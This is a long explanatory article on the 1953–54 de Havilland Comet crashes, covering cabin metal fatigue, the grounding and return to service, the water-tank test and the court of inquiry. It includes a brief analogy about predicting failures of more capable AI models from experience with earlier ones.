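# The de Havilland Comet crashes and the failures that new engineering conditions bring

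## The Comet and the new conditions it flew in

The de Havilland DH.106 Comet was a British four-engined airliner and the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It began flying for the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), the state airline, in May 1952, higher and faster than any airliner before it. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air over the Mediterranean. Investigators traced the first loss to metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, in the wall of the pressurised cabin. Engineers still study the case because the company had used accepted methods and had tested the cabin beyond what the rules required. But nobody had much experience of the conditions the Comet flew in, and it failed in a way its makers had not prepared for.

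De Havilland had built jet fighters during the Second World War and wanted to return to civil aircraft. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the company thought it unwise to build another version of the conventional airliner and hoped that jet engines would put it ahead. There was also a national motive. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Comet's Tale*, the American Douglas DC-3 carried 90 per cent of the world's airline passengers by 1939, and a wartime committee under Lord Brabazon saw Britain's lead in jet engines as a chance to end that dominance.

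Design work on the Comet had begun by the end of September 1946. BOAC and the Ministry of Supply agreed to buy Comets in January 1947, two and a half years before the prototype first flew on 27 July 1949. BOAC started its proving flights in April 1951, and the Comet received a full certificate of airworthiness early in 1952. On 2 May 1952 a Comet left London for Johannesburg with 36 passengers. By 8 April 1954, when BOAC stopped flying the type, Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, or about ten million miles.

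### Why a jet airliner had to fly high

Jet engines of the 1940s burned at least three times as much fuel as piston engines. According to Smithsonian magazine, they used kerosene three to four times as fast at 10,000 ft as at 30,000 ft. The thinner air at high altitude also creates less drag, so the same thrust moves an aircraft faster. To carry a profitable load at high speed over a useful distance, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 ft, about twice as high as the airliners then in service.

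It also had to be light. Withey, a metallurgist at the University of Birmingham, points out in the lecture *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (2019) that the Comet's Ghost engines gave a thrust of only about twice their own weight, where a comparable engine today would give more than six times. The Comet had a maximum weight of 107,000 lb and carried 36 passengers for 1,750 miles. The Lockheed Constellation L-749, a propeller airliner with the same maximum take-off weight, had up to 89 seats and a range of 5,000 miles, according to the aircraft database Aero Corner. The two ranges may assume different loads, but the gap is wide. Any extra structural weight would have reduced the Comet's already small payload. The designers made most of the cabin skin from aluminium alloy 0.71 mm thick, slightly thinner than a bank card, and used 0.91 mm around the windows.

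Flying at 35,000 ft created a further problem because people cannot breathe normally at that height. Air pressure falls from 14.7 lb per square inch at sea level to 10.1 at 10,000 ft and 5.5 at 25,000 ft, according to a worked example in King Air magazine. An airliner that flies high therefore pumps air into a sealed cabin, and the cabin wall has to withstand the difference between the pressure inside and outside. Engineers call the normal difference at cruising height the working pressure and write it as P.

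In the Comet, P was 8.25 lb per square inch, enough to give passengers the air of 8,000 ft while the aircraft flew at 40,000 ft. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* described this as more than half a ton on every square foot of the cabin. In the standard atmosphere, doubling the height from 17,500 ft to 35,000 ft more than doubles the pressure difference that a cabin kept at 8,000 ft conditions has to hold, from about 3.4 to about 7.5 lb per square inch. The cold at that height also increased the temperature difference between the inside and outside of the cabin.

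### Stress, fatigue and the pressure cycle

A plastic carrier bag illustrates most of the engineering terms needed here. When someone lifts a full bag, the weight of the shopping pulls on the handles. Stress is that pull divided by the area of plastic carrying it, so a thinner handle is under higher stress from the same load. If the edge of a handle has a nick in it, the plastic at the tip of the nick takes on the pull that the missing plastic would have carried. This causes a stress concentration, a small area where stress is much higher than around it. The bag may carry a heavy load once with no visible harm, then tear months later under a lighter one, because the nick has lengthened a little on each trip.

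Metal behaves in a similar way, and the slow lengthening of cracks under repeated loads is called metal fatigue. In an aircraft cabin, the load comes from the air inside. *Beyond the limits of imagination*, an account of the crashes by the forensic engineer Brady, compares the Comet to a balloon with an aluminium skin, which fills on the climb and empties on the descent. Each flight normally adds one such pressure cycle.

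For a thin-walled tube, the stress that runs around the circumference follows a simple formula:

stress = P × r / t

Here r is the radius of the tube and t the thickness of its skin. If P rises by half and nothing else changes, the stress rises by half. A thinner skin also raises the stress, and the two effects multiply. Designers can lower the stress by using thicker metal, but that adds weight, and the Comet could carry little extra. The formula applies only to plain skin. Windows, hatches and rivet holes interrupt the skin and concentrate stress at their edges.

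In a note on fatigue printed with the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, the court of inquiry's three expert assessors gave the general rule that the closer the stress comes to the level that would break the metal in one application, the fewer applications it takes to break it by fatigue. Steel can bear repeated loads indefinitely if they stay below a certain level, but aluminium alloys generally have no such level, so in principle every flight adds to the fatigue damage.

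Crack growth also rises steeply with stress. Withey fitted a crack-growth law, first published in 1963, to the results of tests on Comet cabins and found that growth per cycle rises with roughly the fifth power of the stress. On that fit, a 50 per cent increase in stress makes a crack of a given length grow about 7.6 times as fast (1.5⁵), so a designer who assumed that growth rose in proportion to stress would have badly underestimated it.

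Fatigue also builds up separately in each aircraft. Comets had flown a combined total of almost 25,000 hours by April 1954, but the aircraft lost that January had flown only 3,681. The fleet's total was little help in predicting what would happen to one cabin after, say, 10,000 hours. Even cabins built to the same drawings have different fatigue lives. Engineers call this variation "scatter", and the assessors warned that it can be large.

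By 1946 engineers had studied fatigue for about a century, since the axles of railway vehicles began to break, but aircraft designers came to it late. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes the designers of the 1930s as concerned with static strength, meaning the ability to bear a high load once, with little or no thought for fatigue in the airframe. Awareness of fatigue grew between 1940 and 1955, but in the same years metallurgists produced alloys with higher static strength and no matching gain in fatigue strength. The higher static strength allowed designers to put the metal under more stress than before. The Comet was designed in the middle of this period.

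### Earlier pressurised airliners

Pressurised airliners had existed for twelve years when the Comet entered service. The first was the Boeing 307 Stratoliner, which cruised at "14,000 feet or higher" (Boeing, 2003). Boeing built ten of them, and its engineers had already faced the conflict between pressure and weight. Air & Space magazine's *Above It All* quotes the patent of Nate Price, Boeing's ventilation expert, who rejected sea-level cabin pressure because the strengthening it required would have made the aircraft uneconomic. Instead, Price let the cabin pressure fall as the aircraft climbed, to the equivalent of 8,000 ft when it flew at 16,000 ft and 12,000 ft when it reached 20,000 ft.

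Larger aircraft followed after the war, with higher pressures:

| Airliner | Entered service | Height | Highest cruising speed | Working pressure (lb per sq in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 307 Stratoliner | 1940 | cruise up to 20,000 ft | about 220 mph | 2.5 |
| Lockheed Constellation L-749 | 1947 | ceiling 24,100 ft | 345 mph | probably 4 to 5.5 |
| Boeing 377 Stratocruiser | 1949 | ceiling 33,000 ft | 339 mph | about 6.6 |
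| de Havilland Comet 1 | 1952 | cruise above 35,000 ft | 490 mph | 8.25 |

An aircraft's ceiling is the greatest height it can reach, and airlines usually cruised well below it. The web page *Boeing 307 Stratoliner* gives the 307's working pressure, and the page *Boeing 377 Stratocruiser* gives the Stratocruiser's height and speed. The Stratocruiser's working pressure is calculated from a figure on the history site This Day in Aviation, which records that the aircraft could keep its cabin at sea-level pressure up to 15,500 ft. The air outside at that height is at about 8.1 lb per square inch, which is 6.6 less than the 14.7 at sea level.

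The Constellation's figure is an estimate from two conflicting statements about airliners in general. The court of inquiry put the Comet's working pressure about 50 per cent above that in general use, which implies an ordinary value of 5.5 psi. Wanhill and colleagues call it almost double that of its contemporaries, which implies a little over 4 psi. The statements probably rest on different aircraft, and the court's has the advantage that the court heard the designers as witnesses. On either estimate, the Comet had the highest working pressure of the four aircraft. Its pressure was only about a quarter higher than the Stratocruiser's, which looks like the next step in a series, and a smaller one than the step from the 307 to the Stratocruiser.

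The same is largely true of altitude, since the Stratocruiser could in principle climb to within 2,000 ft of the Comet's cruising level. The Comet was about 40 per cent faster. Individually, these were changes of degree, and an engineer might reasonably have expected the methods used for the Stratocruiser to work for the Comet too.

But the Comet made all these changes at once, and they were connected. Its jet engines required it to fly high, which required a pressurised cabin. Because the engines burned a lot of fuel and produced modest thrust, the structure had to be light, so the skin holding that pressure had to be thin. Speed also affected fatigue, because a faster aircraft completes more flights in a year. Ernest Rodley, one of the first Comet captains, told Smithsonian magazine that nobody had taken into account how much faster the Comet would build up pressure cycles than slower propeller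 aircraft did. Rodley was speaking half a century later, and "nobody" may be too strong. But the Comet did build up cycles faster, which added to the effect of the higher stress in its skin.

### Operating regimes and failure modes

An operating regime is the range of conditions in which a system works and for which experience exists. For an airliner, these conditions include height, speed, pressure and load. The propeller airliners of the late 1940s shared roughly the same regime, and the Comet flew outside it. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, its designers relied on well-established methods but knew they were "going outside the range of previous experience", so they decided to test every part of the cabin structure thoroughly.

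A failure mode is a particular way a system can fail, with its own cause and sequence. In a pressure cabin, one failure mode is a window pane blowing out because it is too weak, and another is the skin tearing along a fatigue crack after holding for a thousand flights. Both let the air out, but a single high load will expose the weak pane, while it may take thousands of ordinary loads to expose the crack.

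Designers feared the first of these because windows, doors and hatches had failed in service on earlier cabins, and de Havilland gave the Comet larger margins partly for that reason. The second had no such history in airliners. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study from the American aviation regulator, notes that there were "no precursor events" for the Comet's designers to learn from.

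The steepness of fatigue suggests one way in which an old regime can hide a failure mode. Suppose that a crack in some earlier cabin would have needed 20,000 flights to become dangerous, more than any aircraft of the type had yet made. Raise the stress by half, and on Withey's fit the same crack needs about 2,600. The physical process is the same in both cabins, but in the first it lies beyond the end of anyone's records, and in the second it arrives within a few years of service. (The figures are only an illustration, and leave out the time a crack takes to start.)

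Later design methods still depended on engineers foreseeing what could go wrong. One method, which requires a structure to survive the loss of a part, begins with a list of all the events and failure modes that the structure must withstand. TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies* (2018), a course transcript, notes that events then occurred in service that the designers had not anticipated. Brady argues that engineers can analyse and design only for situations they can imagine.

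The Comet crashes raise the question of whether experience with a technology under old conditions can show how it will fail under new ones. People concerned with artificial intelligence ask this because developers learn how AI models go wrong mainly from the models they already have, while each new generation can do more and acts with less supervision. If those changes amount to new conditions, a good record with earlier models may be weak evidence about how later ones will fail.

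## The accidents, the return to service and the investigation

Three Comets broke up in the air in less than a year. The first was G-ALYV, on 2 May 1953, a year to the day after the jet service opened. It had left Calcutta for Delhi on its way from Singapore to London. About six minutes after take-off, as it climbed towards 7,500 ft in a thunderstorm, its radio went silent, and people on the ground saw it fall in flames. All 37 passengers and six crew died. According to Hansard (1953), the record of debates in Parliament, no passenger had died in a BOAC accident since July 1948.

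### Calcutta

An Indian court of inquiry concluded in less than four weeks that the storm had overloaded the structure, either because the gusts were too strong or because the pilot moved the controls too far or lost control. According to the FAA's case study, the court also asked for a closer examination of the wreckage to find out which part had broken first. It suggested that de Havilland consider changing the controls so that pilots could feel the air loads on them.

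The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, the British government's centre for aviation research, examined the wreckage. Its engineers laid the parts on a hangar floor in the positions they had held in the aircraft and plotted on a map where each had landed. From scratches, dents, paint marks and smoke stains, they worked out that one side of the tailplane had broken first, then the other, then one wing and then the other. The RAE's *Press Visit to R.A.E* (1954), a set of notes for journalists, records that the engineers had ruled out lightning and explosion and found no structural weakness, and that the accident had "probably nothing to do with fatigue". Journalists heard this on 20 January 1954, ten days after the second Comet broke up.

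The official cause of the Calcutta crash has never changed, and the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYV, Saturday 2 May 1953* still gives the Indian court's wording. Some later writers doubt it. Brady remarks that "the storm got the blame". The FAA notes that the official cause still stands, but counts the aircraft among those with window corners worn out by fatigue.

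The physical evidence fits the storm better than a burst cabin. If the cabin had burst, it should have broken before the tail and wings, but at Calcutta the tail failed first. The aircraft was also low, at 7,500 ft, where the air pressure is about 11.1 lb per square inch. Even a cabin kept at sea-level pressure would have held a difference of only 3.6 lb per square inch, less than half the Comet's working pressure (P). Fatigue elsewhere in the structure remains conceivable, but the Farnborough engineers found no sign of it.

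### Elba

The second Comet, G-ALYP, had opened the jet service in 1952. On 10 January 1954 it left Rome for London at 9.31 GMT with 29 passengers and six crew. The weather was good. At about 9.51, as the aircraft approached 27,000 ft, its crew called another BOAC aircraft, but the message broke off after the words "did you get my". Witnesses on the island of Elba saw pieces fall into the sea, one of them on fire. Everyone on board died.

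There was no warning of this in the aircraft's history. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, BOAC had maintained the aircraft on schedule. The previous November, after a repair to the passenger door, engineers had pressurised the cabin to 11 lb per square inch, a third above P, and it had held.

Italian boats recovered 15 bodies. Antonio Fornari, a forensic doctor from the University of Pisa, found injuries from explosive decompression (a sudden loss of cabin pressure) and violent deceleration. The victims had died when they were thrown against parts of the aircraft, and their bodies were burned after death. These findings were consistent with the cabin bursting before any fire started, but could not establish why it burst.

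### What the Abell Committee suspected

BOAC stopped its Comet passenger flights at once. On 11 January it set up a committee to decide what changes would justify resuming them. Charles Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering, led the committee, which included members from de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, the body that set and applied Britain's airworthiness rules. Most of the aircraft was still on the seabed, so the committee worked from a list of possible causes.

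| Suspected cause | The committee's particular concern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flutter (dangerous vibration of the control surfaces) | wear or breakage in the linkage between a surface and its hydraulic unit | special inspection of the linkages and surfaces |
| Structural failure under high load | gusts | survey of every part that earlier experience made suspect |
| Flying controls | faults in the hydraulic units or their linkages | special investigations |
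| Fatigue | the wing | one modification and two special inspections |
| Explosive decompression | weak window panels; damage from boarding steps | review of damage records and repairs |
| Engine installation | fire | removal of every fire risk the members could think of |

The work was thorough, and some of it guarded against failures that no evidence pointed to. Engineers fitted strong steel plate around the turbines in case a blade came off, although no Ghost engine of the Comet's type had ever lost one. Fire was a natural suspect because witnesses had seen burning wreckage fall, and at the end the committee still thought it the most likely cause. But the engines and the burnt middle of the wing, which could show when the fire had started, were still under water when Abell sent in the committee's report on 17 February.

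Fatigue was one of the possible causes on the list. Learning on Screen's *Comets grounded for Examination* (1954), the commentary for a newsreel of 15 January, told cinema audiences that mechanics were checking thousands of parts for it. But the committee looked for fatigue mainly in the wing. Around the time of the Elba accident, the first Comet prototype, which the RAE was testing, had developed cracks near its wheel wells after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. In its notes for journalists, the RAE also described gusts as the main source of fatigue.

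Abell later explained that fatigue had seemed much more likely in the wing than in the cabin, because gusts load a wing many times in a flight while the cabin goes through only one pressure cycle. The reasoning was based on the number of loads, with too little regard for how high the stress was under each one. A test cabin had also survived 18,000 pressure cycles the year before, and de Havilland's chief designer, Ronald Bishop, and its chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, believed this removed any doubt about the cabin's fatigue life.

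The committee had considered both fatigue and a burst cabin, but it expected fatigue in the wing and expected a burst to start with a defective window panel. Nobody asked whether fatigue could burst the cabin.

### The return to service

BOAC's chairman forwarded Abell's report to the Minister of Transport and Civil Aviation on 19 February. He wrote that if no new sign of the cause emerged before the work was finished, BOAC would have taken every possible step before carrying passengers again. The minister asked the Air Safety Board, an advisory panel with no legal powers, for its opinion.

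Sir Frederick Bowhill, the board's chairman, replied on 5 March. He acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba crash and did not rule out an unknown cause common to Elba and Calcutta. But the board believed that "everything humanly possible" had been done and saw no justification for special restrictions. It recommended a return to normal service once engineers had made the modifications and flight-tested the aircraft.

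Lord Brabazon, now chairman of the Air Registration Board, gave similar advice, writing that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested" as a likely cause and that the board saw no reason to keep the Comet out of service. The minister announced the decision to Parliament on 8 March (Hansard, 1954), and the first passenger flight left on 23 March.

There was a case for the decision. Neither British nor foreign authorities normally grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident, and the advisers thought the Calcutta crash had been explained. They also did not expect to learn much more from the wreckage still on the seabed. By 23 March the navy had raised the engines, the middle of the wing and parts of the rear fuselage, but few people foresaw how much more it would recover. The engines had reached de Havilland's works for detailed examination only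 on 21 March.

Brabazon's phrase also shows the weakness of the case. Each modification protected the Comet against a cause that somebody had thought of. If the real cause was among them, the aircraft was probably safer than before, but if it was not, the Comet went back into service with the same danger as in January, however many modifications had been made. The committee had not found the cause, so it could not tell which was true, though two or three months of careful work could easily feel like progress towards safety.

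On 15 February engineers raised the cabin pressure of the third aircraft, G-ALYY, to 11 lb per square inch, and the cabin passed the test, as the Elba aircraft's had in November. Because the test applied the pressure only once, a cabin with a growing fatigue crack could pass it and then burst weeks later at a lower pressure.

### Naples

G-ALYY was on charter to South African Airways. It reached Rome on 7 April and stayed an extra day because of a faulty cable in a fuel gauge. While tracing the fault, mechanics found loose bolts in the left wing, the result of careless work in London, and put them back. The aircraft left for Cairo at 18.32 GMT on 8 April with 14 passengers and seven crew. At 18.57 the crew reported that they were level with Naples and climbing to 35,000 ft. Their last message, at 19.05, gave Cairo their expected time of arrival. The aircraft broke up at about 19.10, killing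 everyone on board. Comets had gone back into service 16 days earlier.

BOAC stopped the flights again that night. Within four days the minister had withdrawn the British certificates of airworthiness from all Comets. On 12 April, members of Parliament asked about security at Rome, the last stop of both aircraft, and John Profumo, a junior minister, said that nobody could yet rule out sabotage (Hansard, 1954). The Spectator (1954) argued that no airliner could succeed while its accidents, however rare, remained unexplained.

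After the Naples crash, ships recovered six bodies, some seats and a little floating wreckage. The rest of the aircraft lay in more than 3,000 ft of water, too deep to salvage. Investigators had to learn about the crash from the aircraft lost off Elba or from experiments.

### Television on the seabed

The search off Elba had begun in January. The Royal Navy fitted out salvage ships at Malta in under a fortnight, with lifting gear, an observation chamber, a large toothed grab and a television camera. No one had used television for this kind of work before. The ships arrived on 25 January and searched in 420 to 600 ft of water. On 12 February the crews first found wreckage with the camera.

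Recovery was slow at first. The navy raised the front of the fuselage on 3 April and larger pieces through May and June. By the end of August it had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft by weight, and the sea and the salvage grab had done surprisingly little damage to the wreckage.

After the Naples crash, the government put Sir Arnold Hall, director of the RAE, in charge of the technical investigation. Hall's staff did not know how much wreckage they would get, so they examined each piece as it arrived and tested several possible causes at the same time. Press notes in the Learning on Screen archive describe 70 flights in a heavily instrumented Comet, G-ANAV, to look for vibration, fuel leaks and dangerous handling.

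The investigators also went back over the Abell Committee's list of suspected causes. Two Comets had now broken up while climbing out of Rome, and the second, lost near Naples, had carried all the modifications meant to address those causes. This made many of the causes less likely, and the investigators began to suspect the cabin more. On 18 April, ten days after the Naples accident, Hall decided to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure. He regarded the test as one of several lines of inquiry.

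### The water tank

The RAE used G-ALYU, a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights with BOAC. Builders put up a steel tank around its fuselage, with seals where the wings stuck out. The tank was 112 ft long, 20 ft wide and 16 ft high, and held 200,000 gallons.

Engineers pressurized the cabin with water because water hardly compresses and so stores little energy under pressure. If a cabin full of compressed air had burst on the ground, it would have exploded with the force of a 500 lb bomb, destroying the cabin and the evidence of where the crack began. When a cabin full of water cracks, the pressure drops with only a mild burst, so engineers can find the origin, repair the damage and continue the test. They also filled the tank around the cabin with water so that the weight of the water inside would not load the structure.

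For each simulated flight, engineers pumped water into the cabin until it reached working pressure, then let water out again. Meanwhile, hydraulic jacks bent the wings up and down to imitate gusts. Each cycle took five minutes and represented a flight of about three hours. About once every 1,000 cycles, engineers raised the pressure to 11 lb per square inch, as airlines did when checking a cabin.

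Testing began early in June. The cabin burst after 1,830 simulated flights, or 3,060 flights including its real ones. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* gives the date as 24 June. The split started at the corner of a window in the forward escape hatch, on the left side. Metal near the edge showed fatigue, and algae in the water had stained the crack, so it must have been open for several cycles before the cabin burst.

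The cabin burst during one of the checks at higher pressure. The court of inquiry saw no significance in this, since the crack would have spread in much the same way after a few more cycles at normal pressure. The test was less severe than real flying because it left out engine vibration and the jolts of take-off and landing. Percy Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might equal about 2,500 in service.

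From then on, the investigation focused mainly on fatigue in the cabin. The tank test had shown that a Comet cabin could fail from fatigue far sooner than anyone had believed, but the Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. Investigators could establish only from the wreckage whether the Elba aircraft's cabin had also failed from fatigue.

### Falling models and the roof panel

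Damage to the wreckage showed that the rear fuselage had struck the water open end first and that the middle of the wing had landed upside down. Fire had burned this part of the wing but not the outer wings or the front and rear of the cabin. The aircraft had evidently come apart high up and fallen in a few big pieces.

To check this, the RAE built 1/36-scale models of the Comet from light wood, designed to break apart near the wing. Engineers launched them from a balloon at a height and speed matched to the scale and photographed the fall. The pieces fell in the positions that the damage had suggested and landed in a pattern similar to that of the wreckage on the seabed.

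The models also helped investigators work out when the fire started. Metallurgists judged that the wing had burned for about three minutes, and calculations and model tests indicated that it took roughly as long to fall from 30,000 ft. The fire had therefore started at about the moment of the break-up.

The RAE still lacked the part of the cabin that broke first. The navy had found nearly everything in one small area, but if the cabin had burst, the pressure should have thrown some panels clear, and these would have come down further back along the aircraft's path. On 6 July the search moved towards Rome, into water so deep that only trawling was practical.

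On 12 August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof from above the front of the wing. According to the FAA's case study, searchers found it within hours, but the dates printed with the court's report show a gap of five weeks. The piece contained two windows that covered aerials for the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation instrument. The Elba aircraft split at one of these windows and the test aircraft at an escape hatch, and nobody knows where the Naples aircraft split. Yet people often blame a square passenger window for the crashes, as Aerossurance points out.

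Examiners could tell which way the cracks had run from the lines on the broken metal. The cabin had split along the top, through the corners of the direction-finder windows, and the cracks had spread forwards and backwards from the rear window. Examiners found fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole at that window's right-hand rear corner. The fracture at the opposite corner passed through a crack about a fifth of an inch long, which workers had made by accident and treated by drilling a small hole at its end. Examiners found no fatigue there. The court thought the bolt hole was the more likely starting point but could not be certain.

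Pieces of the left wing recovered with the panel separately showed that the cabin had burst first, while the aircraft was flying more or less normally. They had scratches and paint from the cabin wall, in a pattern that could have formed only if the wing was still whole when fragments of the cabin flew across it.

### How the evidence excluded other causes

The RAE took wing fatigue seriously as a possible cause, and its tests had shown that the Comet's wing was prone to it. But the marks on the wing ruled it out for the crash off Elba. That wing broke after the cabin, and away from its weak area near the wheel wells.

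The engines needed more work because the inner left one had lost its turbine disc. The steel plate was meant to guard against a disc flying off in the air, which could have wrecked the aircraft. De Havilland's engine company took all four engines apart and found the other three about to fail in the same way. Four engines are unlikely to develop the same fault at once, so the cause was probably outside them.

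A spinning disc resists being tilted and pushes sideways on its shaft. If the wing had pitched nose-down very fast with the engines running, the discs would have bent all four shafts. The company's engineers tested this by swinging a running Ghost engine from a frame like a pendulum. At nearly 180 degrees a second, the hub of the turbine disc broke in the same way as the one in the wreck. The engine in the wreck had therefore lost its disc because the aircraft broke up.

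The burns on the bodies, the three minutes of burning and the untouched parts of the cabin all indicated that the Elba aircraft caught fire after it broke up, so fire did not cause the crash. The Abell Committee had thought fire the most likely cause. The suspicion was reasonable, because the aircraft had spilled fuel while refuelling at Karachi and had trouble with the same equipment again at Beirut.

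The evidence against other possible causes was less direct. Test pilots who flew G-ANAV thought that the controls were unlikely to get them into difficulty, and tests on a laboratory simulator gave the same result. A violent load on the tail might have broken the fuselage, but probably not at the roof above the wing. The cabin pressure could have risen too high only if the pressure control system and a safety valve set to open at 8.5 lb per square inch had both failed. The RAE also found no sign of a bomb.

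At the public hearings, which ran from 19 October to 24 November 1954, only one witness offered a rival theory. Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who made propellers from compressed wood, blamed Redux, the glue de Havilland used to attach about 40 long stiffeners, known as stringers, to the inside of the cabin skin. He argued that on a fast climb the skin would cool and shrink while the stringers stayed perhaps 60 or 70 °C warmer. The difference would strain the glue and, after enough flights, break it. He had examined the wreckage and seen places where the skin had come away from the stringers.

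The RAE had measured the temperature difference in flight at about 10 °C at most. Jablonsky objected that the measurements came from steady cruising and that a climb might be worse, and Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, accepted that this had some merit. The court relied instead on experience with Redux, which de Havilland had used in other aircraft for years without trouble. G-ALYU had flown 3,521 hours with BOAC, through all the temperature changes that worried Jablonsky, and inspectors found its glue sound both before and after the tank test. The impact could also explain the separated skin, since the open rear fuselage had hit the sea at high speed and burst from the inside, tearing apart every kind of joint in that area.

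Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, agreed that the cabin had burst but doubted that fatigue was the reason. He argued that if a Comet cabin typically lasted about 3,000 flights, two failures at around 1,000 would be a remarkable coincidence. Walker did not find the early failures surprising, because fatigue life varies widely in structures under high stress.

Tye, who could suggest no other cause, told the court that the tank test made fatigue possible but not necessarily probable. He argued that if investigators were completely confident they had eliminated every other possible cause, fatigue would become the most probable one. Cohen adopted this reasoning.

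Investigators working by elimination can rule out only the causes they have thought of, a weakness the Abell Committee had already run into. The case for fatigue was stronger because investigators also had physical evidence. The roof panel showed fatigue where the cabin first split, and a tank test had produced the same kind of failure in another Comet.

### The court's findings

Cohen reported on 1 February 1955, and all three expert assessors signed his report. The court found that the Elba aircraft broke up because its pressure cabin failed from fatigue near the direction-finder windows in the roof. De Havilland and BOAC accepted this, and the court did not attribute the accident to anyone's negligence.

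The court was much more cautious about Naples. Without the wreckage it could give no positive answer, and it concluded only that it was "at least possible" that the cause was the same, since the weather, height and time since take-off were similar and the state of the bodies was consistent with a burst cabin. The heights and times were only roughly similar. The Elba aircraft was at about 27,000 ft some 20 minutes after leaving Rome, and the Naples aircraft was near 35,000 ft after about 38 minutes. Still, both were climbing in calm air with their cabins under high pressure, and the tank test had shown that a cabin could fail under that pressure. The court could not rule out that some other defect, such as the weakness in the wing, had contributed.

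## How repeated pressurisation broke the cabin

G-ALYP, the aircraft lost off Elba, first flew on 9 January 1951 and broke up on 10 January 1954. If Withey is right, its roof had a crack about 1.5 mm long from the start, at the edge of a bolt hole near one of the aerial windows, where the bolt's head hid it. The crack grew over 1,290 pressurised flights until the cabin could no longer hold its normal pressure, though it had held a third more than that two months earlier.

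### The pull in the skin

The air in a pressurised cabin pushes outwards on every part of the wall. To find the stress this causes, imagine a slice of the Comet's cabin one inch long, forming a hoop with a top half and a bottom half. The sideways pushes on each half cancel out, leaving a force that drives the halves apart. That force equals the pressure multiplied by the cabin's diameter. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) gives the diameter as 10 ft 3 in, or 123 in. At the working pressure of 8.25 lb per square inch, the force on the one-inch hoop was about 1,015 lb.

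The skin holds the halves together at two places, one on each side of the cabin. Each side carries half the force, about 507 lb, through a strip of metal one inch wide and as thick as the skin. For a cabin of radius r, skin thickness t and any length L, the balance of forces is:

P × 2r × L = stress × 2t × L

The length cancels, which leaves stress = P × r / t, known as the hoop stress. Most of the Comet's skin was 0.028 in thick, which gives 8.25 × 61.5 / 0.028, or about 18,100 lb per square inch. The side panels, which held the passenger windows, were 0.036 in thick, which gives about 14,100. The alloy broke at about 65,000 lb per square inch in a single pull, so the plain skin was stressed to between a fifth and a third of its strength.

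The Comet's cabin was reinforced by circular frames every 21 in along its length and by stringers about 5.5 in apart that ran between them. These carried part of the load. Withey calculates a hoop stress of 128 megapascals (MPa), or about 18,600 lb per square inch, for the thin skin, but the RAE measured a general stress of only 69 MPa, or about 10,000 lb per square inch. He suggests that the frames and stringers account for the difference.

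Frames and stringers can lower the average stress in a fuselage panel but still leave a line of higher stress where the skin meets them. Under pressure, the skin bulges slightly between the stringers and bends at each one. Lockwood Taylor (1957), in *Stress in a Curved Skin Panel of a Pressurized Fuselage*, analysed a strip of skin supported in this way. The stringers passed some of the load to the frames, but the bending usually raised the highest stress above that in a plain tube.

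### What a window does to the stress

A passenger window in the Comet was 16.6 in wide and 14 in high. Unbroken skin in its place would have carried up to 507 lb of tension per inch of width, or about 8,400 lb in total. With the window there, the metal on either side had to carry this load. Stress was highest at the corners, and tighter corners raised it further. The frame around the window took some of the load but could not remove the peak stress.

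The RAE measured the effect with strain gauges, small sensors glued to metal to record how much it stretches. Atkinson and colleagues report the results for a Comet called G-ALYR. At the top rear corner of one passenger window, the highest gauge reading corresponded to a stress of 40,800 lb per square inch. A gauge cannot sit on the edge of an opening, so the engineers extended the curve of readings to the edge and estimated a stress of 47,700 there. At the bottom rear corner of the same window they found 35,500. The escape hatches had wider corners than the windows, with a radius of 4 in rather than 3 in. Measurements on three Comets showed that the average stress was about 20 per cent higher at the window corners than at the hatch corners.

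The general stress around the openings was two to three times that in the rest of the cabin, and it fell quickly with distance from the edge. At the outer row of rivets around an opening, it was about 20,000 lb per square inch, perhaps half the value at the edge.

### Two figures for the stress at a corner

At the court of inquiry, de Havilland and the RAE gave different figures for the stress near the corners. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, mentioned 28,000 lb per square inch. After the tank test, the RAE put strain gauges on G-ALYU and estimated 43,000 at the edge of the skin. It added 2,700 for gusts and other flight loads, for a total of 45,700, about 70 per cent of the alloy's strength.

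According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, the court's expert assessors thought it misleading to compare the two stress figures directly. De Havilland's figure was an average over a strip of skin two or three inches wide, and covered cabin pressure alone. The RAE's was for the point where the stress was highest. If the stress fell in a straight line from 43,000 at the edge to 13,000 three inches away, the average over those three inches would be 28,000. The real curve was not straight, but the example shows that both figures could be correct.

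De Havilland distrusted the higher figure of 43,000 for the stress at the edge because the company had tested a section of cabin to twice the working pressure without breaking it. The stress in that test should have reached 86,000, some 30 per cent more than the metal could bear. The assessors explained that aluminium alloy does not snap as soon as one small area reaches its limit. The overstressed metal stretches permanently, and the metal around it takes up more of the load. An approximate calculation by Sir Arnold Hall, the RAE's director, also gave a similar result to the gauges. The assessors concluded that the stress at the edge was probably over 40,000 and far higher than de Havilland had suspected.

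When a structure bears a single high load, local stretching evens out the peaks in stress, so the average stress is a fair guide to whether the structure will break. Fatigue, however, starts at the peaks, where every flight strains the same small area again. De Havilland had calculated the average to design test pieces, and it relied on the tests to show whether the cabin was strong enough. The average was reasonable for designing test pieces, but it could not be used to predict how many flights the corner of a window would last.

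### Why a high stress means a short life

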